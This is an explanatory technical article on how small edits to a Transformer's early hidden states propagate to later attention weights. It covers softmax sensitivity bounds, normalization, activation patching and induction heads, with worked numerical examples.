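# How small changes in a Transformer's early layers affect its later attention weights

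## How a changed hidden state can reach a later attention weight

A Transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, a probability for every possible next token. The network keeps one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token, and a stack of similar layers updates that vector one after another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while larger models have dozens of layers. Each layer computes attention weights, which determine how much each token's update draws on each earlier token.

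A layer's attention weights depend on its input hidden states, which depend on the attention weights of the layers below. The architecture therefore allows a change to an early hidden state, whether from a researcher's edit or an instruction at the start of the prompt, to alter how much a token attends to other tokens twenty layers later. Only experiments can show whether this happens in trained models, and by how much.

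### One token through one layer

The vector for one token at one layer is its hidden state. Layers add to this state and do not replace it. With $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

A token's hidden state after layer 20 is its starting vector (its embedding) plus everything the first twenty layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel in which information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. A vector added after layer 1 is therefore still in the sum at layer 20 without any layer having to copy it forward, though later layers may cancel it or add much larger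 vectors.

A normalization step rescales the hidden state before a block uses it. The classic version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling the whole state therefore leaves the block's input unchanged, which is one reason to measure a perturbation relative to the size of the state.

The attention layer comes next. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the normalized state $x$ by three learned matrices:

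$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The query $q_i$ expresses what token $i$ looks for, the key $k_j$ what token $j$ can be matched on, and the value $v_j$ what token $j$ passes on. The attention score is the scaled product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

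$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream of token $i$.

The feed-forward block (often called the "MLP") comes last and applies a nonlinear function to each token's state separately. It can't move a change from one token to another, but it can amplify, erase or redirect a change already present.

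### The causal mask

The causal mask restricts the sum in the softmax to positions up to $i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as reading from the current and earlier positions and writing to the current one. A change at one token can therefore affect only that token and later ones. For example, an instruction can influence the hidden states of the rest of a prompt if it comes first, but not if it comes last.

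*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026) shows the pattern in GPT-2 small with two sentences that differ only in whether a "stranger" or a "visitor" appears beside a gate. The states for the opening "A" are identical at every layer, while the states at the swapped word differ from the start. All later tokens start from identical embeddings, and the difference between the two runs then grows with depth.

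### The query, key and value routes

Suppose we edit the hidden state of token $p$ after layer 1, then measure the weight $a_{ij}$ that a head in layer 20 gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$. The edit can change this weight in three ways.

- **Through the query.** The state of the reading token $i$ carries the change, so its query differs, and the scores for all the tokens it reads can shift together.
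- **Through the key.** The state of token $j$ carries the change, so its key differs. Only the score for $j$ moves, though the other weights must adjust because the shares sum to one.
- **Through values.** A head somewhere between layers 2 and 19 passes on a different value from the changed token, and so alters the state of some other token. That token's query or key then differs in layer 20.

Changing a value vector never changes the attention weights of the head that uses it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) likewise distinguishes query and key composition, which change where a later head attends, from value composition, which changes what it transfers. Elhage and colleagues introduced these terms. If the change is at a position $p$ other than $i$ or $j$, an intermediate head must carry it to $i$ or $j$ before it can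 affect any attention weight between them.

Real models combine these routes. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". *Talking Heads* (2024) describes part of how it does this. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) attends from the second "John" back to the first and writes information about the duplication, which enters the values of head 7.9. The output of heads like 7.9 then changes the queries of later heads such as 9.9, so these later heads give less weight to the repeated name. The information written in layer 3 thus changes an attention weight in layer 9, first through a value and then through a query. The best-known example of the key route is the induction head, whose keys carry information about the preceding token.

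Most changes reach most heads only weakly, because each head reads a small part of the hidden state, 64 dimensions out of 768 in GPT-2 small. Murphy measured this with 80 pairs of texts that differed in one noun. The method retrains the model with a little noise in every read, so that two states count as different only to the extent that the next block could statistically distinguish them. A random 64-dimensional projection preserved about a tenth of the difference between two states, and the keys of most heads preserved no more. The keys of seven heads in the middle layers preserved noticeably more. Six of these heads have a known link to induction, and in all but one of the seven, the queries and values stayed near the random baseline. The result comes from a noisy copy of one small model, and Murphy excluded swaps that caused large differences. A difference in a key also may not change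 any attention weight much. Still, the result suggests that where a perturbation enters and its direction will matter at least as much as its size.

### Later states, later weights and output

An early change can alter later hidden states, later attention weights, or the model's output. These effects are easy to confuse, but they don't always occur together, as a toy example with one attention head shows. The head attends to two earlier tokens, A and B, each with a hidden state of three numbers. The first number is the token's key, the second is its value, and the third is unused. The query is 1, the example omits normalization, and the model's prediction depends only on the number the head outputs.

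| State of A | State of B | Weights on A and B | Number delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 0), unedited | (0, 5, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 5 |
| (2, 5, 4) | (0, 5, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 5 |
| (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 5 |
| (2, 9, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 0.88, 0.12 | 8.5 |

Changing the first number in A's hidden state changes the attention weights a lot but doesn't change the output, because both tokens have the same value. Changing the second number changes the output but not the weights. Changing the third affects only the hidden state itself.

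In practice weights and values usually change together. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) splits the resulting change into two parts, and for a single head the split is exact. With primes for the perturbed run,

$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j + \sum_j a'_j\, (v'_j - v_j).$$

If a head's attention weights change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) while the values change from (10, 0) to (8, 2), its output falls from 9 to 5.6. Of that 3.4 drop, 3 comes from the reallocated attention and 0.4 from the changed values. A large shift in an attention map is therefore a reason to look for an effect on the output, but it doesn't prove there is one.

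### Measuring a changed attention pattern

The simplest measure is the change in the attention weight on one token. If the weights over three tokens go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the weight on the first token has changed by −0.3. The same subtraction works for the total weight on a group of tokens, such as those in an instruction.

Total variation distance measures the change across the whole attention pattern. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) applies the same formula to output probabilities. In this example, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3, so 30 percent of the attention has moved.

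Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each pattern with the average of the two, here (0.55, 0.35, 0.1):

$$\text{JSD}(a, a') = \tfrac12 \sum_j a_j \log_2\frac{a_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j a'_j \log_2\frac{a'_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \tfrac12 (a_j + a'_j).$$

The example gives a divergence of 0.08 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence is larger when attention moves to a token that had none before. Going from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) also has a total variation of 0.3, but a divergence of 0.18 bits. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this divergence to compare each head's attention on a clean prompt with its attention on the same prompt with extra text around it. This requires first aligning the tokens that the two prompts share, since the added text shifts their positions.

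Some studies report entropy, a measure of how spread out the attention is. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, divides each run's entropy by the maximum possible at that position, then subtracts the clean run's value from the perturbed run's. Entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes. If the weights change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the entropy stays the same although 60 percent of the attention has moved.

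### Activation patching

Comparing two runs shows that something changed, but not what caused it. Activation patching addresses the cause by replacing some of a model's internal values in one run with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one value, such as the feed-forward output at one layer, with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the model holds that information. To study attention, a researcher replaces a value in an early layer in the same way and records the attention weights in later layers as well as the prediction.

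An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching limits the change to one chosen component, such as the queries of a single head, while activations along other routes keep their original values.

What a patching experiment tests also depends on the direction of the replacement. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether they are necessary for it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one of them won't reveal its role. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption method and metric can also change the conclusion, so a single patching score may be misleading.

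### When a small change is more than trivial

A perturbation is "small" here if its length is a small fraction of the length of the state it changes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) studies Pythia-410M, an open 24-layer model whose middle-layer states have lengths of about 15 to 25. A perturbation of length 1 is therefore 4 to 7 percent of the state's length. A perturbation of length 5 is 20 to 30 percent by the paper's estimate, which is hard to call small. There is no agreed cut-off, and the number of edited tokens also matters, because a 5 percent change at one token is a much milder intervention than a 5 percent change at every token.

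Three tests help to decide whether an effect on later attention is nontrivial.

Rounding error alone can change a Transformer's outputs, so a change in attention weights should be compared with the change that rounding produces. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice, with rounding each time, gives 256, while adding 2 once gives 258. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through Qwen3-14B, using a 32-bit run as the reference. Each layer introduced new rounding error and inherited errors from the layer below and from the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The squared error grew roughly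 exponentially with depth. Answers to medical multiple-choice questions stayed the same until the error passed a threshold, then began to flip. Even 1 percent of the squared error that BF16 normally accumulates was above that threshold. A sensible minimum for a meaningful change is the difference in attention weights between two runs of the same prompt under different numerical settings.

A norm-matched random control tests whether an edit's effect is specific to the instruction or concept under study. The control adds a random vector of the same length at the same place. If it changes the later weights just as much as the edit does, the experiment has found only general sensitivity. The length of a change predicts little by itself. Vardhan and Teja either rescaled the states or rotated them in a random direction, with the same displacement of 1 at every token in layers 8 to 15. Rotation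 raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009. In TinyLlama, which uses a different normalization, rescaling did more damage than rotation. In a space of a thousand dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the state, so adding it mostly rotates the state. An edit that mainly rescales the state may look weak beside the control for that reason alone.

To test whether the changed attention weights alone affect the output, one can insert them into an otherwise clean run. A common alternative keeps the perturbation but holds the weights at their clean values, then measures how much of the effect remains. Results vary from case to case. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), an added vector steers a model's behaviour by changing how queries line up with keys, and holding attention nearly fixed removes most of the steering. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng,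 Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report that vectors controlling whether a model refuses a request keep most of their effect even when every attention score is frozen.

When Vardhan and Teja restored the attention layers' clean outputs in their rotated runs, 28 percent of the added loss disappeared. Those outputs depend on both the attention weights and the values, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the weights. Blocking a route can also understate its importance, because other heads sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation replaced about 70 percent of a disabled component's contribution.

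## One attention head: how far its weights can move

When a perturbation reaches an attention head, the changed hidden states can alter the products of queries and keys, which are the attention scores. Softmax then turns the changed scores into changed attention weights. How far the weights move depends heavily on how the head spread its attention before the perturbation, so the same change in a score can move several percent of the attention in one head and almost none in another.

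### From hidden states to scores

Let Δ stand for the difference between the perturbed run and the clean run. Multiplying out the new query and the new key gives

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\Delta q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot \Delta k_j + \Delta q_i \cdot \Delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The third term is a product of two small changes. If the query and the key each change by 5 percent, this term is usually about a twentieth as large as either of the other two, so a first-order calculation drops it.

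The effect of a change on a score depends on the change's direction as well as its size. Take a head with 64 dimensions, a query and a key that both have length 8, and a change of length 0.4 (5 percent) in the query. If the change points along the key, the score rises by 0.4 × 8 / 8 = 0.4. If it points in a random direction, the score typically changes by about 0.05, and if it is perpendicular to the key, the score doesn't change at all.

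### From scores to weights

Softmax has a convenient property. To get the new weights, multiply each old weight by $e^{\Delta s_j}$ and rescale so that they sum to one again:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j\, e^{\Delta s_j}}{\sum_m a_m\, e^{\Delta s_m}}.$$

For small changes $e^{\Delta s}$ is close to $1 + \Delta s$, which gives the first-order response

$$\Delta a_j \approx a_j \Big(\Delta s_j - \sum_m a_m \Delta s_m\Big).$$

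An attention weight changes by its current size times the difference between its own score change and the attention-weighted average score change. If every score rises by the same amount, the average does too, so this difference is zero and the weights don't change. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 therefore give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.

A changed query often produces such a common shift. Putting $\Delta s_j = \Delta q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ into the formula gives

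$$\Delta a_j \approx \frac{a_j\, \Delta q \cdot (k_j - \bar k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \bar k = \sum_m a_m k_m.$$

For a given query, the attention weights depend only on the differences between keys. If all the keys share a large common component, the query can change a lot along that component without changing the weights.

The Jacobian of softmax collects these responses in one matrix. Its entry for weight $j$ and score $m$ is $a_j(1-a_j)$ when $j = m$ and $-a_j a_m$ otherwise. For weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 it is

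$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & -0.16 & -0.06 \\ -0.16 & 0.18 & -0.02 \\ -0.06 & -0.02 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because any attention weight one token gains is lost by the others. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the weights.

The same rule applies to groups of tokens. If a small change raises the score of every token in an instruction by $c$, and those tokens together receive a share $p$ of the attention, their share rises by about $p(1-p)c$. With $c = 0.2$, an instruction that receives half of the attention gains about 0.05, and one that receives 10 percent gains about 0.018.

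### The same push on two heads

As an example, two heads each attend to three tokens. The first has scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second has scores of 8, 1 and 0. In both, a perturbation adds 0.2 to the second token's score.

| Scores | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.6652 | 0.2447 | 0.0900 |
| 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.6310 | 0.2835 | 0.0854 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.998754 | 0.000911 | 0.000335 |
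| 8, 1.2, 0 | 0.998553 | 0.001112 | 0.000335 |

The second token's attention weight rises by 0.0388 in the first head and by 0.0002 in the second, about 200 times less. The first-order formula predicts 0.0370 and 0.00018, which are within 5 and 10 percent of the exact values.

The second head is saturated, meaning that nearly all its attention is already on one token. Its response is weak because the formula multiplies every score change by the current weight, and the weights on the other tokens are tiny. However, the second token's weight grew by 22 percent in the saturated head and by only 16 percent in the other, so reporting relative changes would make the saturated head look more responsive.

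Saturation protects a head only against small changes. Raising the second token's score by 7 instead of 0.2 makes it equal to the first token's, and each of the two then gets half of the attention. The first-order formula predicts a gain of less than 0.01 because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

### Re-routing and mixing

A perturbation can change a head's output by changing its weights or its values. To first order the two effects add up:

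$$\Delta o \approx \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j}_{\text{re-routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{mixing}}.$$

Re-routing multiplies the change in weights by the old values, and mixing multiplies the old weights by the change in values. An exact account also needs the cross term $\sum_j \Delta a_j \Delta v_j$. This term is negligible for small perturbations, but not in the earlier example of a head whose output fell from 9 to 5.6, where re-routing contributes −3, mixing −1.6 and the cross term +1.2. The exact split given there included the cross term in the second part.

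Substituting the first-order weights into the re-routing term gives

$$\sum_j a_j\, (\Delta s_j - \overline{\Delta s})(v_j - \bar v),$$

where the bars mark attention-weighted averages. This is the covariance between the score changes and the values, so re-routing affects the output only if the tokens that gain attention carry different values from the tokens that lose it.

The attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so the weighted average of the values never changes by more than the largest change in any single value. Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026) show this in *SIEVE* for a model whose values they deliberately suppress. The average usually changes by less, because a token with a weight of 0.1 passes on a tenth of its change. But if all the values change by the same vector, the average changes by that vector too, whatever the weights are.

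When a head's attention saturates on one token, re-routing stops but mixing continues. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) multiply all of a head's inputs by a growing factor $R$. Except in the rare case of tied scores, the attention settles on one token exponentially fast, so the re-routing terms vanish even though they carry a factor of $R^2$. The head then copies changes in that token's value, and its attention weights stay fixed. Castin and colleagues call this limit oversimplified, since real heads usually give noticeable weight to more than one token. But it shows how an early change could pass through many heads without altering their attention, then alter the attention of a less saturated head in a later layer.

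### Bounds on the softmax step

A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Much earlier work assumed a constant of 1 for softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is ½ in every $p$-norm, including ordinary vector length. No smaller constant works for all inputs. With ordinary length, the ratio of output change to input change can approach ½ when two tokens share the attention equally and the rest get almost none.

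In the example above, the push of 0.2 can therefore change the vector of weights by at most 0.1. The actual changes have lengths of 0.052 for the first head and 0.00028 for the saturated one, so the bound is about 2 times the actual change for the first and 350 times for the second. Real models can come close to the bound. Nair added small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and found ratios of weight change to score change as high as 0.4999 and 0.4995. These are the maxima over all heads, layers and tokens, so they don't show how common such sensitivity is.

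Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, replaced the universal constant with an exact factor for each attention pattern. Suppose that every score may change by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The worst case raises the scores of some set of tokens $S$ by the full $\varepsilon$ and lowers all the others by $\varepsilon$. Relative to the rest, the set has moved up by $2\varepsilon$, so by the group rule its total weight $p(S)$ rises by about $2\varepsilon\, p(S)(1-p(S))$. The most damaging set is the one whose weight is closest to one half. This leads to the factor

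$$\theta(p) = 4 \max_S\, p(S)\,(1-p(S)),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. To first order, the largest possible total variation distance between the old and new attention patterns is $\theta\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, up to 9 percent of the attention can move in the first example head and 0.05 percent in the saturated one.

The factor is high whenever the tokens can be split into two groups that receive roughly equal attention, even if the attention is far from uniform. It falls only when one token dominates. The factor is 0.36 when the largest weight is 0.9, and 0.04 when the largest weight is 0.99. If no weight exceeds 0.3, the factor is at least 0.91. In Emadi's early training runs, at least half of the sampled attention patterns in each sampled layer kept a factor near 1.

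The table compares this factor with the largest response, measured by vector length. The example above used Nair's bound for the same measure.

| Attention pattern | Largest change in weights per unit change in scores, by vector length | θ |
|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated example (0.9988, 0.0009, 0.0003) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| First example (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Half each on two tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
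| Uniform over 100 tokens | 0.01 | 1 |

In the last row, uniform attention is very stable by one measure and as sensitive as attention can be by the other. Both results are correct because the measures capture different kinds of change. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses vector length and concludes that the softmax Jacobian is small near both one-hot attention (all on one token) and uniform attention. But if 50 of the 100 scores rise by 0.2 and the other 50 fall by 0.2, each weight changes by only 0.002. This change is tiny when measured by vector length, yet it moves 10 percent of the total attention. For experiments that report total variation, $\theta$ is the better guide.

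If only one token's score changes, the weights move much less. In the uniform pattern, adding 0.2 to one score raises that token's weight from 0.01 to about 0.012. A head with diffuse attention is therefore sensitive to a change in its query, which can shift many scores at once, but a change in one key has little effect on it.

### Why a whole head has no universal bound

Softmax limits how much the weights can change when the scores change, but the attention formula doesn't limit how much the scores respond to the hidden states. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

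Their argument is easiest to follow when each hidden state is a single number. Suppose the reading token has state 0, two other tokens have states 1000 and −1000, and the queries, keys and values all equal the states. The query is 0, so all three scores are 0, each token gets a third of the attention, and the output is 0. If the reading token's state changes from 0 to 0.001, the scores become approximately 0, 1 and −1, the weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the output rises to 575. The response grows with the variance of the states that the head reads, so spreading them further apart can make it arbitrarily large.

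In trained Transformers, a normalization step before the head limits the size of the states it receives. That step also determines how much of a perturbation reaches the head.

### What normalization does to a perturbation

Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the state's entries. The Jacobian of LayerNorm, in the form Emadi uses, is

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \text{diag}(\gamma) \Big( I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat x \hat x^\top}{d} \Big),$$

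where $\gamma$ is the learned scale, $d$ the number of entries, $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones and $\hat x$ the state after centring and division by $\sigma$. The second term in the bracket removes any change that adds the same number to every entry. The third removes almost all of any change that points along the centred state and would only make it longer or shorter. The factor in front divides whatever remains by $\sigma$, which is the length of the centred state divided by $\sqrt d$.

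If the state is (2, −2, 0, 0), with $\sigma = 1.41$, and we ignore the learned scale, adding 0.2 to every entry does not change the normalized state, and neither does adding (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). But adding (0, 0, 0.2, −0.2) changes the last two entries of the normalized state from 0 to about 0.14 and −0.14. If the state were (20, −20, 0, 0), the same perturbation would change them by only about 0.014.

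Two perturbations of equal length can therefore have very different effects on the next head, because the effect depends on the size of the part perpendicular to the state, relative to the size of the state. If the state grows while a perturbation in the residual stream stays the same length, the perturbation has less and less influence on later heads. It keeps its influence only if the layers in between amplify it.

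RMSNorm, the simpler version in many recent models, doesn't subtract the mean but also removes changes along the state's direction. Such changes can still affect later blocks, because the next block adds the same output as before to a longer or shorter state, so the sum points in a slightly different direction. This may partly explain why rescaling did so much damage to TinyLlama in Vardhan and Teja's experiment.

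### Bounds for normalized inputs

Normalization keeps every input to the head within some maximum length $R$, and this is enough for a finite bound. For attention with a causal mask over $n$ tokens, Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt3\, \|W_V\| \sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where the norm $\|W\|$ is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the sequence length. This doesn't mean that each token becomes more sensitive in a longer text. The bound measures the combined change over all tokens, and one changed token can affect every token that attends to it. Emadi measured only the worst-affected token and obtained a bound that doesn't depend on length.

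Attention is less sensitive on ordinary text than in the worst case. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, Castin and colleagues found that the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT, an early Transformer, grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so it about doubled when a passage was 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, sensitivity did grow with the square root of the length. In trained GPT-2, however, it could grow faster than the square root. They suspect this happened because longer inputs also had larger states after normalization.

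The bound is too loose to predict the effect of a particular edit. With states of length 21.5 (about the average on real text for one of the BERT models), 100 tokens, and $\|W_V\|$ and $\|A\|$ both equal to 1, it is about 8,000. It would therefore allow a perturbation of length 0.1 to change the head's outputs by a combined 800. But each output is an average of vectors no longer than 21.5, so no perturbation can change the outputs by more than a combined 430.

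Yudin and colleagues improved on it by including the attention pattern itself. Their bound for one head is

$$\|W_V\| \Big( \|P\| + 2\, \|X\|^2\, \|A\|\, \max_i \|J_i\| \Big),$$

where $P$ is the matrix of all attention weights, $X$ the matrix of all input states, and $J_i$ the softmax Jacobian for reading token $i$. The first term covers mixing and the second re-routing. If every token's attention is saturated, all the $J_i$ are close to zero and only mixing remains, in agreement with the fixed-wire limit.

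In theory, this bound can grow faster with sequence length than the bound by Castin and colleagues. But in a large vision Transformer with 196 positions, the $J_i$ were small enough to make it clearly tighter than all earlier bounds across heads and layers. The comparison covered only images. Because the bound takes the maximum over reading tokens, a single token with evenly split attention can determine its value for the whole head.

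### Why the bounds don't predict what happens over many layers

If one step amplifies a change by at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, together they amplify it by at most $K_1 K_2$. If a block's output is added to the residual stream, and the block alone amplifies a change by at most $K$, the limit becomes $1 + K$ because the original change also passes through. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives both rules. Multiplying the limits for all the layers between an early edit and a later head gives an upper limit on how much the edit can be amplified by the time it reaches the head's input.

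The limit quickly becomes useless as layers are added. A factor of 1.1 per layer grows to 6.7 after 20 layers, and a factor of 2 grows to about a million. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so a limit of that size allows any change in the attention weights.

The factors are often far too high. For LayerNorm, the worst case is a state whose entries are all almost equal, so that $\sigma$ is close to zero and only a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, a common setting, and the learned scale is 1, the bound is 316. For an ordinary state with 1,024 entries and a length of 20, $\sigma$ is about 0.6 and the actual factor is 1.6.

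Even with accurate factors, the product assumes that each layer amplifies exactly the direction of the previous layer's change and that nothing cancels. Emadi gives a counterexample in which the state is one number and the layers alternately add and subtract a fraction $a$ of it. With $a = 0.5$, the rule for residual blocks allows a factor of 1.5 per layer, or about 3,300 over 20 layers. But each pair of layers multiplies a perturbation by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so less than 6 percent of it is left after 20 layers.

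Goh and colleagues apply the product rule to changes introduced at several layers of a Transformer and point out that the result doesn't imply that a perturbation grows. The same limit allows an edit to disappear in the next layer or to redirect a head 20 layers later. The outcome depends on the actual states, the direction of the edit and how saturated each head is on the given text, so researchers have to perturb trained models and measure the effect.

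## Induction heads: an early layer decides where a later one looks

The induction head is the best-understood case of an early layer controlling a later attention weight. When a text contains the sequence A B and then A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. To do this, it depends on the output of another head in an earlier layer.

### How the two heads work together

1. At B, a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it, which is A. The head adds a vector to B's hidden state that amounts to a mark: "the previous token was A". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
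2. At the second A, a head in a later layer computes a query from A's identity. B's key now contains the mark, so the query and the key match and B gets a high attention score.
3. The later head attends to B and copies B's identity into the state of the second A. The probability of B as the next token rises.

Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in 2021 in a two-layer model with attention but no feed-forward blocks. The induction heads worked even on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

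A simplified calculation shows how closely the later weight depends on the earlier head. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the embeddings of the two tokens, $w$ for the weight that the early head gives to A when it updates B, and $M$ for the matrix that turns A's state into the early head's output. Without normalization, and leaving out everything else in the network, B's state becomes $e_B + w M e_A$. The later head's score for B is then

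$$s = \frac{(W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + w\,\frac{(W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K M e_A)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The second term is the mark's contribution, which is proportional to an attention weight from an earlier layer. Suppose a full-strength mark adds 6 to B's score, and B and ten other tokens would otherwise all score 0.

| Early head's weight on A | Later score for B | Later weight on B |
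|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.976 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.957 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.668 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.091 |

Weakening the mark by a tenth takes only 2 percent of the attention away from B, because the later head is nearly saturated. Halving the mark takes away 31 percent.

### Composition through keys, queries and values

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. The induction head is an example of key composition, because what the earlier head wrote enters the later head's keys. In GPT-2 small, head 7.9 influences head 9.9 through query composition.

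Value composition leaves the later head's attention weights unchanged, and the two heads together behave like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. If the last token attends to B with a weight of 0.5 in the later head, and B attends to A with a weight of 0.8 in the earlier head, then A's information reaches the last token with a weight of 0.4.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues at first found strong composition only through keys, between the induction heads and one previous-token head. After correcting a software bug, they found that the attention weights of two of the induction heads also depended on an early head that attends to the last several tokens.

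### What happens without induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected these heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a prompt to predict what follows. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved abruptly. An architectural change that shifted when the heads could form also shifted the improvement. Disabling induction heads in small trained models sharply reduced in-context learning.

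Crosbie and Shutova later confirmed the ablation result in much larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they disabled a small share of the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32 percent, to near random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models also became substantially worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

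These ablations are good evidence that models rely on induction heads, but they don't test whether an earlier layer determines where the later head attends. Disabling the later head removes its output whether or not an earlier layer's output had guided its attention. A direct test has to leave the later head in place and change only the input used to compute its keys or queries.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

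Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). They first split hidden states into features using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a recognizable concept, such as "first name".

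An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if both states are sums, the score is a sum over pairs. With $f_a$ for the strength of feature $a$ at the reading token, $g_b$ for the strength of feature $b$ at the token it reads, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ for their directions,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, (W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K u_b) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

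Each term is the amount that one query-side feature and one key-side feature together add to or subtract from the score. If a pair contributes 3 and an early perturbation weakens its key-side feature by 10 percent, the score falls by 0.3.

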